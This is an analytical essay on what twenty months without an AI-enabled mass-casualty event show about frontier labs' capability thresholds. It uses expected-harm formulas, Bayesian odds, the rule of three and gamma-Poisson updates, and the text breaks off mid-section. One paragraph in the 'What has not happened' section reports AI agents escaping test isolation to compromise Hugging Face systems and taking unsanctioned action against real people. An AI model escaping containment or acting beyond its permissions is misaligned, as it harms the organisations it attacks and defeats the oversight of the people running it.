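# What the absence of catastrophe shows after AI models meet a proposed danger threshold

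## Which triggers have been met, and four readings of what followed

Since September 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing safety policies. In these policies, a company describes something a future model might be able to do, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, and promises stronger protections, or a halt, once a model can do it. That condition is a trigger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used "tripwire" for much the same thing and called the promises "if-then commitments". By December 2025 twelve companies had such policies. Nine of them included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

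The early policies were plans for models that did not yet exist. In the spring of 2025, developers began to act on these plans, adding safeguards and releasing the models to the public. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, whether the AI company or someone else takes it. As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of anyone using an AI model to cause a mass-casualty event.

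At least four explanations fit that record. The companies may have set their thresholds too low. The safeguards may have worked. The danger may be real even though no one has yet been willing to exploit it. Or a year and a half may be too short to tell. Which explanation is right matters because a developer who concludes that the threshold was too low will want to relax the protections, which would be a serious mistake if they are what prevented harm.

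### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most triggers are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and size of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

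The AI companies' biological thresholds include no figures like those. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The definition does not include an estimate of how many people would try or how many others would die.

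Companies prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate a risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that, but advise companies to settle on a tolerable level of risk first, work back to the capability at which a model would exceed it, and then use that capability for everyday decisions. They thought the companies had mostly skipped the first step. The companies had asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid much less attention to how likely the harm was. This can make a threshold too restrictive, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. Koessler and colleagues raised the suspicion that the thresholds were too low before the quiet period began, in a paper from June 2024, almost a year before Anthropic acted on CBRN-3.

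The wording also varies between companies. For its "High" biological level, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model adds expected harm at a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI, so its trigger is close to a risk threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, the same model can meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capabilities but not Google DeepMind's cyber threshold.

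Google DeepMind describes its levels as points where models may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures", and Karnofsky's tripwires likewise concern a model in wide use without strong protections. If a company meets a trigger, adds the promised safeguards and then sees no catastrophe, that is the outcome it planned for.

### From a test score to harm

Between a high score on a dangerous-capability test and an actual catastrophe there are several links. The score has to reflect a real ability to help. Someone has to attempt an attack. The attempt has to succeed, and the success has to do damage. Anterola and colleagues put the later links into a formula:

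**expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

They apply it to each route of attack separately, subtract the harm the same route would have produced without AI, and add up the differences. In symbols, the harm AI adds is the sum over all routes *j* of [(*N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ with AI) − (*N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ without AI)].

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that one group every five years attempts a biological attack, that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that a success kills 10,000 people. Expected harm is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 20 deaths a year. A model that triples the chance of success raises the figure to 60. That is a large increase in risk, but the probability of a successful attack in any one year rises only from 0.2% to 0.6%, so almost every year passes without one in either case.

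An attacker has to get through every step of a long process, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and an even chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. A model that makes one step certain would do extremely well on a test of that step, but it would raise overall success only to about 6%. If another step is close to impossible, the model's help barely changes the overall chance. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the experts the company consulted thought weapons work was similarly prone to failure, with one or more bottlenecks in many cases. They also expected most of an AI model's help to come through repeated exchanges over a long period.

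How a company releases a model matters too. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor of 1 if the public can reach the model through the developer's own service, and by less if access is restricted. The factor can be higher than 1 for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and strip out the protections.

To fill in the formula for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate of worldwide damage, but they chose most of the other values themselves, as illustrations. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High biological level also came with no predicted toll, so the policies themselves contain no forecast that the absence of an attack could contradict.

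The formula also leaves out the step from a test result to the model's real ability, which it takes as given. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that the companies' tests were much easier than the tasks they were meant to warn of. Answering questions about biological weapons, for example, is much easier than coaching an amateur through making one. A model that fails an easy test is far from the threshold, but one that passes could be well short of it or already past it. He proposed adding the hardest practical test, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a weapon. He conceded that success in a controlled setting might not carry over to the real world, but argued that developers whose model passes should assume a strong possibility that it has the capability. Developers who follow this advice will sometimes act as if a model has crossed a threshold when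 it hasn't.

### The triggers that models have met

| Date | Trigger | Model | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level score on the Virology Capabilities Test | OpenAI's o3 | Nothing: an outside test, not a company's trigger |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, tied to CBRN-3 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that the model needed them |
| June–July 2025 | OpenAI's High biological level | ChatGPT agent | Treated the model as High, as a precaution |
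| February 2026 | OpenAI's High cyber level | First model at this level | Treated the model as High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical cyber level | GPT-6 Astra | Found that the model met it |

ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, is a set of rules for guarding a model against misuse and theft. Anthropic applied these rules to Claude Opus 4 after the model did better than its predecessor on weapons-related test tasks and some outside testers told the company that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and it kept open the option of returning to the lighter protections. If Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, the absence of catastrophe since its release has no bearing on whether CBRN-3 is in the right place.

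OpenAI's biological entry is similar. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that in June 2025 its models were approaching the High level. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent under the High safeguards, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The virology result is a different kind of trigger, because no company had promised to do anything if a model reached that score. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety wrote the test around practical laboratory problems. o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. The result counts as a trigger here because other researchers had asked forecasters how much the risk of a man-made epidemic would rise once a model reached expert level.

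Critical is the only threshold for which the developer went from being unable to rule it out to concluding that its model had met it. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached Critical. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and had built working attacks from them. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber functions.

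Outside evidence supports this rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network without planting a way in, and both Astra and its successor broke into it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result is evidence of their ability but doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

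### What has not happened

The question's premise is that no one has used AI to cause a mass-casualty event since models met the triggers. This is fairly solid for biological weapons, because an attack that killed many people would be hard to miss. Investigators might not learn, however, that the attacker had used a model.

It is weaker for cyberattacks. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year (90% confidence interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion). AI could be adding several billion dollars to that total through thousands of small crimes, and the increase would be too small to detect within that range. The totals therefore can't show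 that AI has done no harm, even if it has caused no catastrophe.

There have also been incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July 2026, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, its agents escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Neither incident was a mass-casualty event, and neither needed a malicious user. The Hugging Face case complicates the idea that thresholds err only on the side of caution. Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, was not involved, so the agents responsible were below the company's highest cyber threshold.

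### Four readings of the quiet period

On the *threshold too low* reading, models met the trigger but the danger hardly grew, so AI has barely changed the product in the formula. For example, a model might give a student advice on a difficult laboratory procedure that would earn full marks in an exam, and the student might still ruin every culture.

In the *safeguards worked* reading, the danger would have grown without safeguards. For example, the developer's filter could block a model's answer to someone with bad intentions, or the answer could get through and a company that sells synthetic DNA could refuse the order. The AI developer would never hear of the refused order, so it might credit its own filter when the supplier had prevented the harm.

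*Latent danger* is a real increase in what people could do that causes no harm until some further condition is met, usually the presence of a willing attacker. If a family leaves its key under the doormat on a street where no burglar has ever looked, the house becomes easier to rob but isn't robbed. The number of attempts is at or near zero, so multiplying it by the chance of success also gives a number at or near zero, however much that chance has risen.

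The last reading is *too little time*. A group might have everything it needs for an attack except time, because it began planning in the month after a model's release and needs two years to prepare. This reading can also apply when no plot is under way. If the yearly chance of an attack has tripled from a very low level, the first attack after the increase may still be decades away.

More than one reading can be true at once. Filters might stop careless attackers while the few capable ones are still at work. The reading that is right for biology may also be wrong for cyberattacks, where there are many attackers and an attempt can take hours. But the readings imply different outcomes if conditions change. If the safeguards were removed, someone who believes they worked would expect harm, while someone who believes the threshold was too low would expect little difference. Someone who believes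 the danger is latent would worry most if a determined group appeared.

### Two ways for a threshold to be miscalibrated

A threshold is miscalibrated when crossing it does not bring the level of risk it was meant to mark. People who say a threshold was too low can mean either of two things, and often do not say which.

If a model meets a trigger and no catastrophe follows, the test may not track real ability, because the model can answer the questions but cannot get a novice through the work. In that case the threshold may be sensible, and the remedy is a harder test. Or the ability may be real but add little risk, because other steps still defeat the novice, the same help was already available elsewhere, or hardly anyone wants to use it. A harder test would not help then, and whoever set the threshold would have to move it or estimate the likelihood, which Koessler and colleagues found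 missing.

The scarcity of attackers matters differently in each reading. It does not affect whether a test tracks ability, since a model that cannot really help would be as useless to a hundred attackers as to one. But scarcity hides the test's fault, because nobody discovers that the model's advice is useless if nobody tries to use it.

Where the ability is real, it may add so little risk mainly because there are few attackers. Koessler and colleagues list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors among the factors besides a model's capabilities that determine risk. But rare attacks can still do serious harm. In the invented example above, reducing attempts from one every five years to one every fifty would lower expected deaths with AI from 60 a year to 6, but each successful attack would still kill 10,000 people.

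The scarcity of attackers is also consistent with two of the readings. The threshold was too low as a marker of risk if attackers will stay few, but the danger is latent if they are few only for now. A model could end the scarcity by making an attack look feasible to people who would otherwise never have considered one. The choice between the two readings depends on how many attackers there will be, which no test of a model can settle. Someone who expects more attackers would want the trigger to be met while they are still rare, because protections take time to build. Anthropic gave a version of this reason in May 2025, when it said it wanted the ASL-3 protections running before it was sure it needed them, partly because it expected to have to correct them in use.

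## Probability theory: how much an uneventful year weighs

People who expected a catastrophe once models met the triggers, and have seen none, have a reason to worry less. How much less depends on how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Someone who was nearly certain of an attack within a year was wrong, but someone who put the chance at one in a hundred already expected a quiet year, so getting one gives them little reason to worry less.

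### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard method for working out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with two competing hypotheses and with odds, meaning the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, a probability of about 91% for the first hypothesis, and a ratio of one tenth turns them into 1 to 10, or about 9%.

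If an attack would make a claim of danger more probable, the absence of an attack must make it less probable, because today's probability is a weighted average of what it would be in the two cases. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally, although the absence of an attack may lower the probability by only a tiny amount.

Not observing something counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made observing it probable. Philosophers of science often illustrate this with fossils. If two living species share an ancestor, animals with features in between must once have existed. But most animals leave no fossil, and most fossils are still in the ground, so a collector who finds no intermediate form has learned very little about whether there was a common ancestor. If every animal left a fossil and collectors had dug up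 all of them, finding no intermediate form would be close to decisive evidence against a common ancestor.

The missing thing also has to be something people would have noticed. *The epistemology of absence based inference* uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's term "epistemic coverage" for how reliably a source reports what is true in some area. News coverage would be excellent for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths but is poor for a plot that someone abandoned in a garage, so the lack of stories about such plots is little evidence of how many there were.

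### Twenty quiet months

The earliest trigger in the previous section's list is o3's expert-level score on the virology test in April 2025, twenty months before December 2026. Two hypotheses about those months give different chances of a catastrophe, defined here as a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. On the first, the threshold was well placed and no safeguard reduced the risk, so the chance was 1.5% a year. On the second, the models added no risk and the chance stayed at 0.3% a year. Both figures are median estimates by the experts surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

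A year passes quietly with a probability of 98.5% on the danger hypothesis and 99.7% on the other. If the risk is constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance of *t* quiet years in a row is 0.985ᵗ or 0.997ᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives

**likelihood ratio after *t* quiet years = (0.985 / 0.997)ᵗ**

The chance of getting through twenty months (1.67 years) without a catastrophe was 97.5% under the danger hypothesis and 99.5% under the other, so the ratio is about 0.98. Someone who gave the danger hypothesis 50% should now give it about 49.5%. A sceptic should move from 10% to 9.8%, and a worried person from 90% to 89.8%. Both would be updating correctly, and they would still disagree almost as much as they did in April 2025.

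Evidence against added risk builds slowly as uneventful years pass. It would take about 91 years without a catastrophe to favour the no-added-risk hypothesis by a factor of 3, which would lower the probability someone gives to added risk from 50% to 25%. A factor of 10 would take about 190 years. These figures assume a constant risk from the first day, and would be different if the risk were delayed or changed over time.

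The same twenty months are much stronger evidence against claims of higher risk. Suppose someone had said in April 2025 that such an epidemic now had a 50% chance of happening each year. If that were true, the chance of twenty months without one would have been only 31%. If we had considered this claim and a hypothesis of near-zero risk equally likely at the start, the claim's probability would fall from 50% to about 24%. The table compares four claims with the same alternative, a risk of 0.3% a year.

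| Claimed risk per year | Chance of twenty quiet months | Probability of the claim now, if it began at 50% | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 97.5% | 49.5% | 190 |
| 10% | 84% | 46% | 22 |
| 50% | 31% | 24% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2% | 2% | 1 |

An attack would have changed opinion far more than its absence did. Such an epidemic was about five times as probable on the 1.5% hypothesis as on the 0.3% one, so a single case would have raised the probability of the 1.5% hypothesis from 50% to about 83%, even before anyone asked whether the attacker had used a model. Cancelling that increase would take about 133 quiet years. Bayes' rule requires this imbalance because the possible changes must average out to zero. Someone at even odds in April 2025 faced about a 1.5% chance of a 33-point rise and a 98.5% chance of a half-point fall. A person who takes the danger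 seriously should therefore expect to become slightly less worried in almost every year, even if the danger is real.

### The rule of three

The calculation above needs two hypotheses with numerical probabilities, which doctors often lack. They may know only that a new operation has gone well every time so far, and want to know how dangerous it could still be. In their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand gave them a short answer. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is at most about 3/*n*.

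Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain where the 3 comes from. If the chance of the event is *p* per trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%, since any higher risk would make a clean record less likely than that. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* as 1 minus the *n*th root of 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30.

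Eypasch and colleagues, who are surgeons, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The records were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

With 1.7 years in place of patients, the rule gives 3/1.7, or 176% a year, which can't be a probability, because the approximation is inaccurate with so few trials. The exact formula gives 83%, so twenty months without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 83% a year. Lowering that limit to 1.5% would take about 200 years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.3% would take about 1,000.

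Counting something more plentiful than years, such as conversations, adds no information. People have had billions of conversations with AI models since April 2025, and none of them led to a mass-casualty attack. With *n* in the billions, 3/*n* is minute, but it is a limit on the risk per conversation, and there will be billions more conversations. If the next twenty months contain as many as the last twenty, the limit on the expected number of catastrophes is *n* × 3/*n*, which is 3, the same as when we count years.

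It would be better to count serious attempts. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. A drug trial with no patients would report no side effects even if the drug were dangerous. Likewise, if nobody made a serious attempt at a biological attack with a model's help after April 2025, the record puts no upper limit on the chance that such an attempt would succeed. That chance is the part of the expected-harm formula that a more capable model is most likely to change.

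People also mistake the rule's limit for an estimate. Regulators require the rule in drug safety, where it can overstate the frequency of a side effect that no trial observed, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, regard 3/*n* as a worst case and suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate. For a hospital that has treated 50 patients without a preventable death, their formula gives 0.8%, while the rule of three gives 6%. For 1.7 years without a catastrophe, it gives almost one in four a year, far above the survey's figures. A count of zero over such a short time can't produce a sensible estimate by itself. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution to the zero-count problem in classical statistics and concluded that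 Bayesian methods are necessary. Here, that means starting from an estimate and adjusting it to account for the time without a catastrophe.

### Adjusting an estimate: the gamma-Poisson update

Most people have a rough, uncertain estimate of the rate rather than an exact figure such as 1.5% or 0.3%. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to represent both the estimate and the uncertainty. It is a curve over all possible rates, with a shape that depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. It can be read as the opinion of someone who has already watched for *b* years and seen *a* events, though neither number has to be whole.

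If catastrophes occur independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the update is simple addition. After *k* events in *t* further years, *a* becomes *a* + *k* and *b* becomes *b* + *t*. Nuclear engineers use the same rule for the failure rates of pumps and valves, and Kasperek, in *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization*, applies it to the Leibstadt power plant in Switzerland. When nothing has happened, *k* is zero and only the denominator grows:

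**expected rate before = *a* / *b***

**expected rate after *t* quiet years = *a* / (*b* + *t*)**

Suppose three people all expect 0.015 catastrophes a year, close to the 1.5% risk in the running example, but differ in how confident they are in that estimate.

| Opinion held as if after seeing | Expected rate before | After twenty quiet months | Quiet years needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 events in 6.7 years | 1.5% | 1.2% | 6.7 |
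| 1 event in 67 years | 1.5% | 1.46% | 67 |
| 10 events in 667 years | 1.5% | 1.50% | 667 |

The person in the first row is very unsure of the rate. They think it is probably close to zero, but they give some weight to much higher rates, which raise their average to 1.5%. A short quiet period makes those high rates less likely, so their estimate drops by a fifth. The person in the last row is confident that the rate is near 1.5%, so their estimate hardly changes. People who were unsure about the danger in 2025 therefore have more reason to relax than people who were confident that it was small but real.

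Martz (1979), in *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, updated an estimate from the US government's Reactor Safety Study with the record of American power reactors, which had run for 310 reactor-years without a core melt. One version of his starting estimate had a mean of 8.0 melts per 100,000 reactor-years and carried as much weight as 10,000 reactor-years of experience. The update lowered the mean by about 3%, to 7.8.

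An uneventful record lowered the estimate much more in a medical example from Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established dye for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new dye had caused none in 167. Winkler and his colleagues started from the old dye's rate but gave it only as much weight as data from 28 patients. (For a chance per patient, the matching curve is a beta distribution, which works in much the same way.) The 167 patients without a reaction cut the estimate to 0.022%, about a seventh of its starting value. The size of the cut depends on how large the uneventful record is compared with the experience behind the starting estimate. The record was six times as large as that experience for the dye, but only about a thirtieth as large for the reactors.

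Choosing a starting estimate takes judgement, even when the aim is a neutral one. Winkler and colleagues found that the starting points statisticians usually consider neutral give different results. With the same 167 patients, the 95% upper limit could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. The choice soon stops mattering when there are many events, but with zero events it determines the answer. Anyone who says the quiet period shows that the risk is low has also chosen a starting point, whether or not they have written it down.

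Choosing a high number to be safe does not help either. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. The rule of three gives a cautiously high rate of false alarms, which makes the illness look less likely: the chance that Casey was ill comes to 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under their best estimate of the rate. Similarly, an analyst who doubles the baseline from 0.3% to 0.6% to be safe reduces the apparent effect of AI models from a fivefold increase to a two-and-a-half-fold increase.

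### Can the claim of danger ever fail?

If twenty months without a catastrophe are barely evidence against the danger, and ninety years would be only modest evidence, a critic may object that nobody could ever refute the claim and that its supporters can repeat it every year.

The objection fails for strong claims, because uneventful years soon count heavily against them. Anyone who gave a 90% yearly chance of catastrophe in April 2025 has already lost the argument, and a claim of 50% would face a ratio of 10 against it within three and a half uneventful years. The objection has more force against people who made a strong claim and now defend a weak one. Someone who predicted an attack within a year and now speaks of 1.5% has abandoned the first claim and should say so. The objection also has force against claims with no number, such as those behind the developers' biological thresholds.

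A long quiet period doesn't refute a claim of 1.5% a year, but all claims about rare events are hard to test by waiting, including reassuring ones. The American aviation standard in the previous section allows one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, confirming that from the accident record alone would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure. The critic's own position, that the models added no risk, is just as hard to refute by waiting, since an attack could be part of the 0.3%.

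Engineers deal with this by testing the parts. Analysts in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 could not wait for core melts, so they broke a melt down into smaller, observable failures, estimated the chance of each, and combined the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the same difficulty for AI. Researchers can show that a model of catastrophic risk is accurate only by comparing it with catastrophes, which the model is meant to help prevent. Near misses might serve instead, but the records of them are poor. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking components of a risk model separately when nobody can check the whole. They also warn that AI systems are harder to break down than reactors, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model.

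Bayes' rule allows new evidence that isn't statistical. George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh, whose method Martz had criticised, made this point in a reply printed after his letter. They wrote that for events as rare as core melts, new evidence would almost always be expert opinion. Martz wanted to base the starting estimate on opinion and then update it with the operating record. Under either approach, the result depended mostly on evidence other than the operating record.

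The absence of an attack can also help researchers decide what to check. Matthew Brewer, a philosopher who studies reasoning in geology, defends arguments from missing evidence because they give researchers a framework for investigating the assumptions around a hypothesis. Expecting an attack by now means assuming that models help a novice, that somebody wants that help, that the safeguards let it through, and that the remaining steps take less than twenty months. The lack of an attack casts a little doubt on these assumptions as a group, and researchers can examine each one directly.

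### Observations that would separate the four readings

The survey's numbers provide a yearly risk for each of the four readings of the quiet period. If the threshold was too low, the risk stayed at 0.3%. If safeguards worked, it was about 0.4%, the experts' median for a world with protected models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. If the danger is latent, the risk remains near 0.3% until a willing attacker appears. If too little time has passed, the risk has been 1.5% all along, and the quiet period had a 97.5% chance of happening anyway.

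A period without catastrophe is least informative about the comparison that matters most to a developer considering relaxing its protections. If annual risks of 0.4% and 0.3% start out equally likely, twenty months without a catastrophe lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 49.96%. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the lower risk would take about 1,100 years. As long as no attacker appears, the absence of catastrophe is equally likely whether the danger is latent or the threshold was set too low, so the likelihood ratio stays at exactly 1 however long the period lasts.

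Other observations can be much stronger evidence than an uneventful year. Suppose researchers run a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model. Using invented numbers, say the trial has an 80% chance of showing a large improvement if models can help novices and a 10% chance if they can't. A large improvement then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that models can help from 50% to 89%. At the rates in the running example, a quiet period would need to last about 170 years to carry as much weight.

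Such a trial would show only whether the ability is real, not whether anyone wants to use it. Distinguishing effective safeguards from latent danger requires evidence about whether capable people tried and were refused, or never tried. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so several modest pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but two reports about the same blocked plot count as only one piece.

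According to Jackson and colleagues, capability tests are better at showing that an ability exists than at showing how likely anyone is to use it, incident records often leave out whether AI played a part, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data from both tests and incidents. The last two columns of the table list findings that would be more probable or less probable if each reading were true than if its rivals were.

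| Reading | Chance of twenty quiet months | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | 99.5% | Novices with a model do no better at real laboratory work than novices with older tools; attackers with unprotected models keep failing at the same steps | Large improvements in realistic trials, together with signs that many people want to attack |
| Safeguards worked | 99.3% | Records of capable people whose serious attempts ended at a refusal, a ban or a rejected order; more harm where protections are weaker | Equally capable models without protections in wide use for years, with serious attempts and no added harm |
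| Latent danger | 99.5% | Large improvements in realistic trials, but almost no serious attempts, even with unprotected models | Many determined attempts with a model's help that fail anyway |
| Too little time | 97.5% | Plots found while still in preparation; near misses; a first attack after a delay | Many decades of quiet with capable models in wide use and no effective safeguards |

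## Delay, changing risk and survivorship: when silence says even less

Treating all twenty months since April 2025 as evidence assumes that an attack could have come at any point, that the risk was the same throughout, and that everyone would know if an attack had happened. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the absence of a known attack is weaker evidence than the twenty months suggest.

### Plots take time

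If an attack takes *L* years from the attacker's first use of a model, no such attack can happen in the first *L* years after the model's release, however dangerous the model is. After *t* years without such an attack, only *t* − *L* of them count as evidence.

To estimate *L* for conventional terrorism, Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used court records and news reports to date the start and end of 30 plots. He estimated that the average plot lasts 270 days and that 95% last between 33 and 750 days. If *L* is nine months, only eleven of the twenty months without a catastrophe count as evidence. Someone who began at even odds on the claim that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 50% should then still give that claim about 35%, compared with 24% if all twenty months counted.

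Kaplan's plots are an imperfect guide to attacks with an AI model's help. Most of them ended in an arrest, so the durations often reflect how long the police took, and attackers left alone might have needed longer. Most of the plotters also planned to use bombs or guns, which take less preparation than a biological weapon. Estimates differ even for conventional attacks. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, found that preparations generally began less than six months before an attack, though international groups took longer. The weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran from 1990 to 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. If *L* is five years, twenty months without a catastrophe are no evidence about plots that began with a model's help. A useful model might also shorten the preparation, so nobody knows the right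 figure. For many cyberattacks *L* is probably short, so delay is a poor reason to discount the absence of a catastrophe.

Kaplan also estimated how many plots are in progress at any moment. The average number is the rate at which plots start multiplied by how long they last. About three datable plots start each year and last 0.74 years each, which gives an average of 2.3. Including the plots he could not date raises this to 2.6. The same calculation applies to the invented example in the first section, where one group attempts a biological attack every five years. If each attempt takes five years to prepare, one is under way at any time on average, even during long periods without an attack.

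### Risk that rises from model to model

When the risk changes over time, the chance of a quiet period depends on the accumulated rate, which is the yearly rate added up over the whole period:

**chance of a quiet period = exp(−accumulated rate)**

Suppose the rate of catastrophe starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every six months as models improve. After *t* years the rate is 0.1% × 4ᵗ, and the accumulated rate is 0.001 × (4ᵗ − 1) / ln 4. After two years the current rate is 1.6% a year, sixteen times the starting rate, but the accumulated rate is 0.0108, so the chance of having seen no catastrophe is still about 98.9%.

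| Years since the start | Current rate per year | Chance of having seen nothing so far | Chance of a catastrophe in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 98.9% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 95.6% | 13% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 83% | 43% |

If the risk doubles every six months, more than half of the risk in the first two years falls in the last six months. Two years without a catastrophe are therefore only as informative about the current rate as eight months without one at that rate. No quiet period, however long, is more informative than about nine such months.

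The blogger Scott Alexander gives a medical example in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A patient takes 100 mg of an experimental drug against a doctor's advice and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, and is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never knew which dose would be fatal, and each safe dose was poor evidence that the next, higher dose would be safe.

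Self-driving car engineers face the same problem whenever the software changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how much an old version's miles without a death count as evidence that a new version is safe. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count. In one example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to establish its own safety. But the engineers are only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, so the new version still needs about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses different assumptions and finds that 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old conditions can replace about 120 in the new ones.

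Both calculations assume that the new situation is probably no more dangerous than the old one. But AI developers build each flagship model to be more capable than the last, so its dangerous capabilities are probably greater too. A year without catastrophe from Claude Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence about the risk from GPT-6 Astra, which had been public for only three months by December 2026. The inference is stronger from a more capable model to a less capable one. If Astra causes no catastrophe over many years, a weaker model with similar safeguards probably wouldn't have caused one either.

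### Harm that nobody notices or traces to AI

People can count a catastrophe as AI-assisted only if they notice it and learn that a model played a part. If they do so in a fraction *d* of cases, the accumulated rate in the formula is multiplied by *d*. At a constant risk, twenty months with a 50% chance of detection provide as much evidence as ten months with certain detection.

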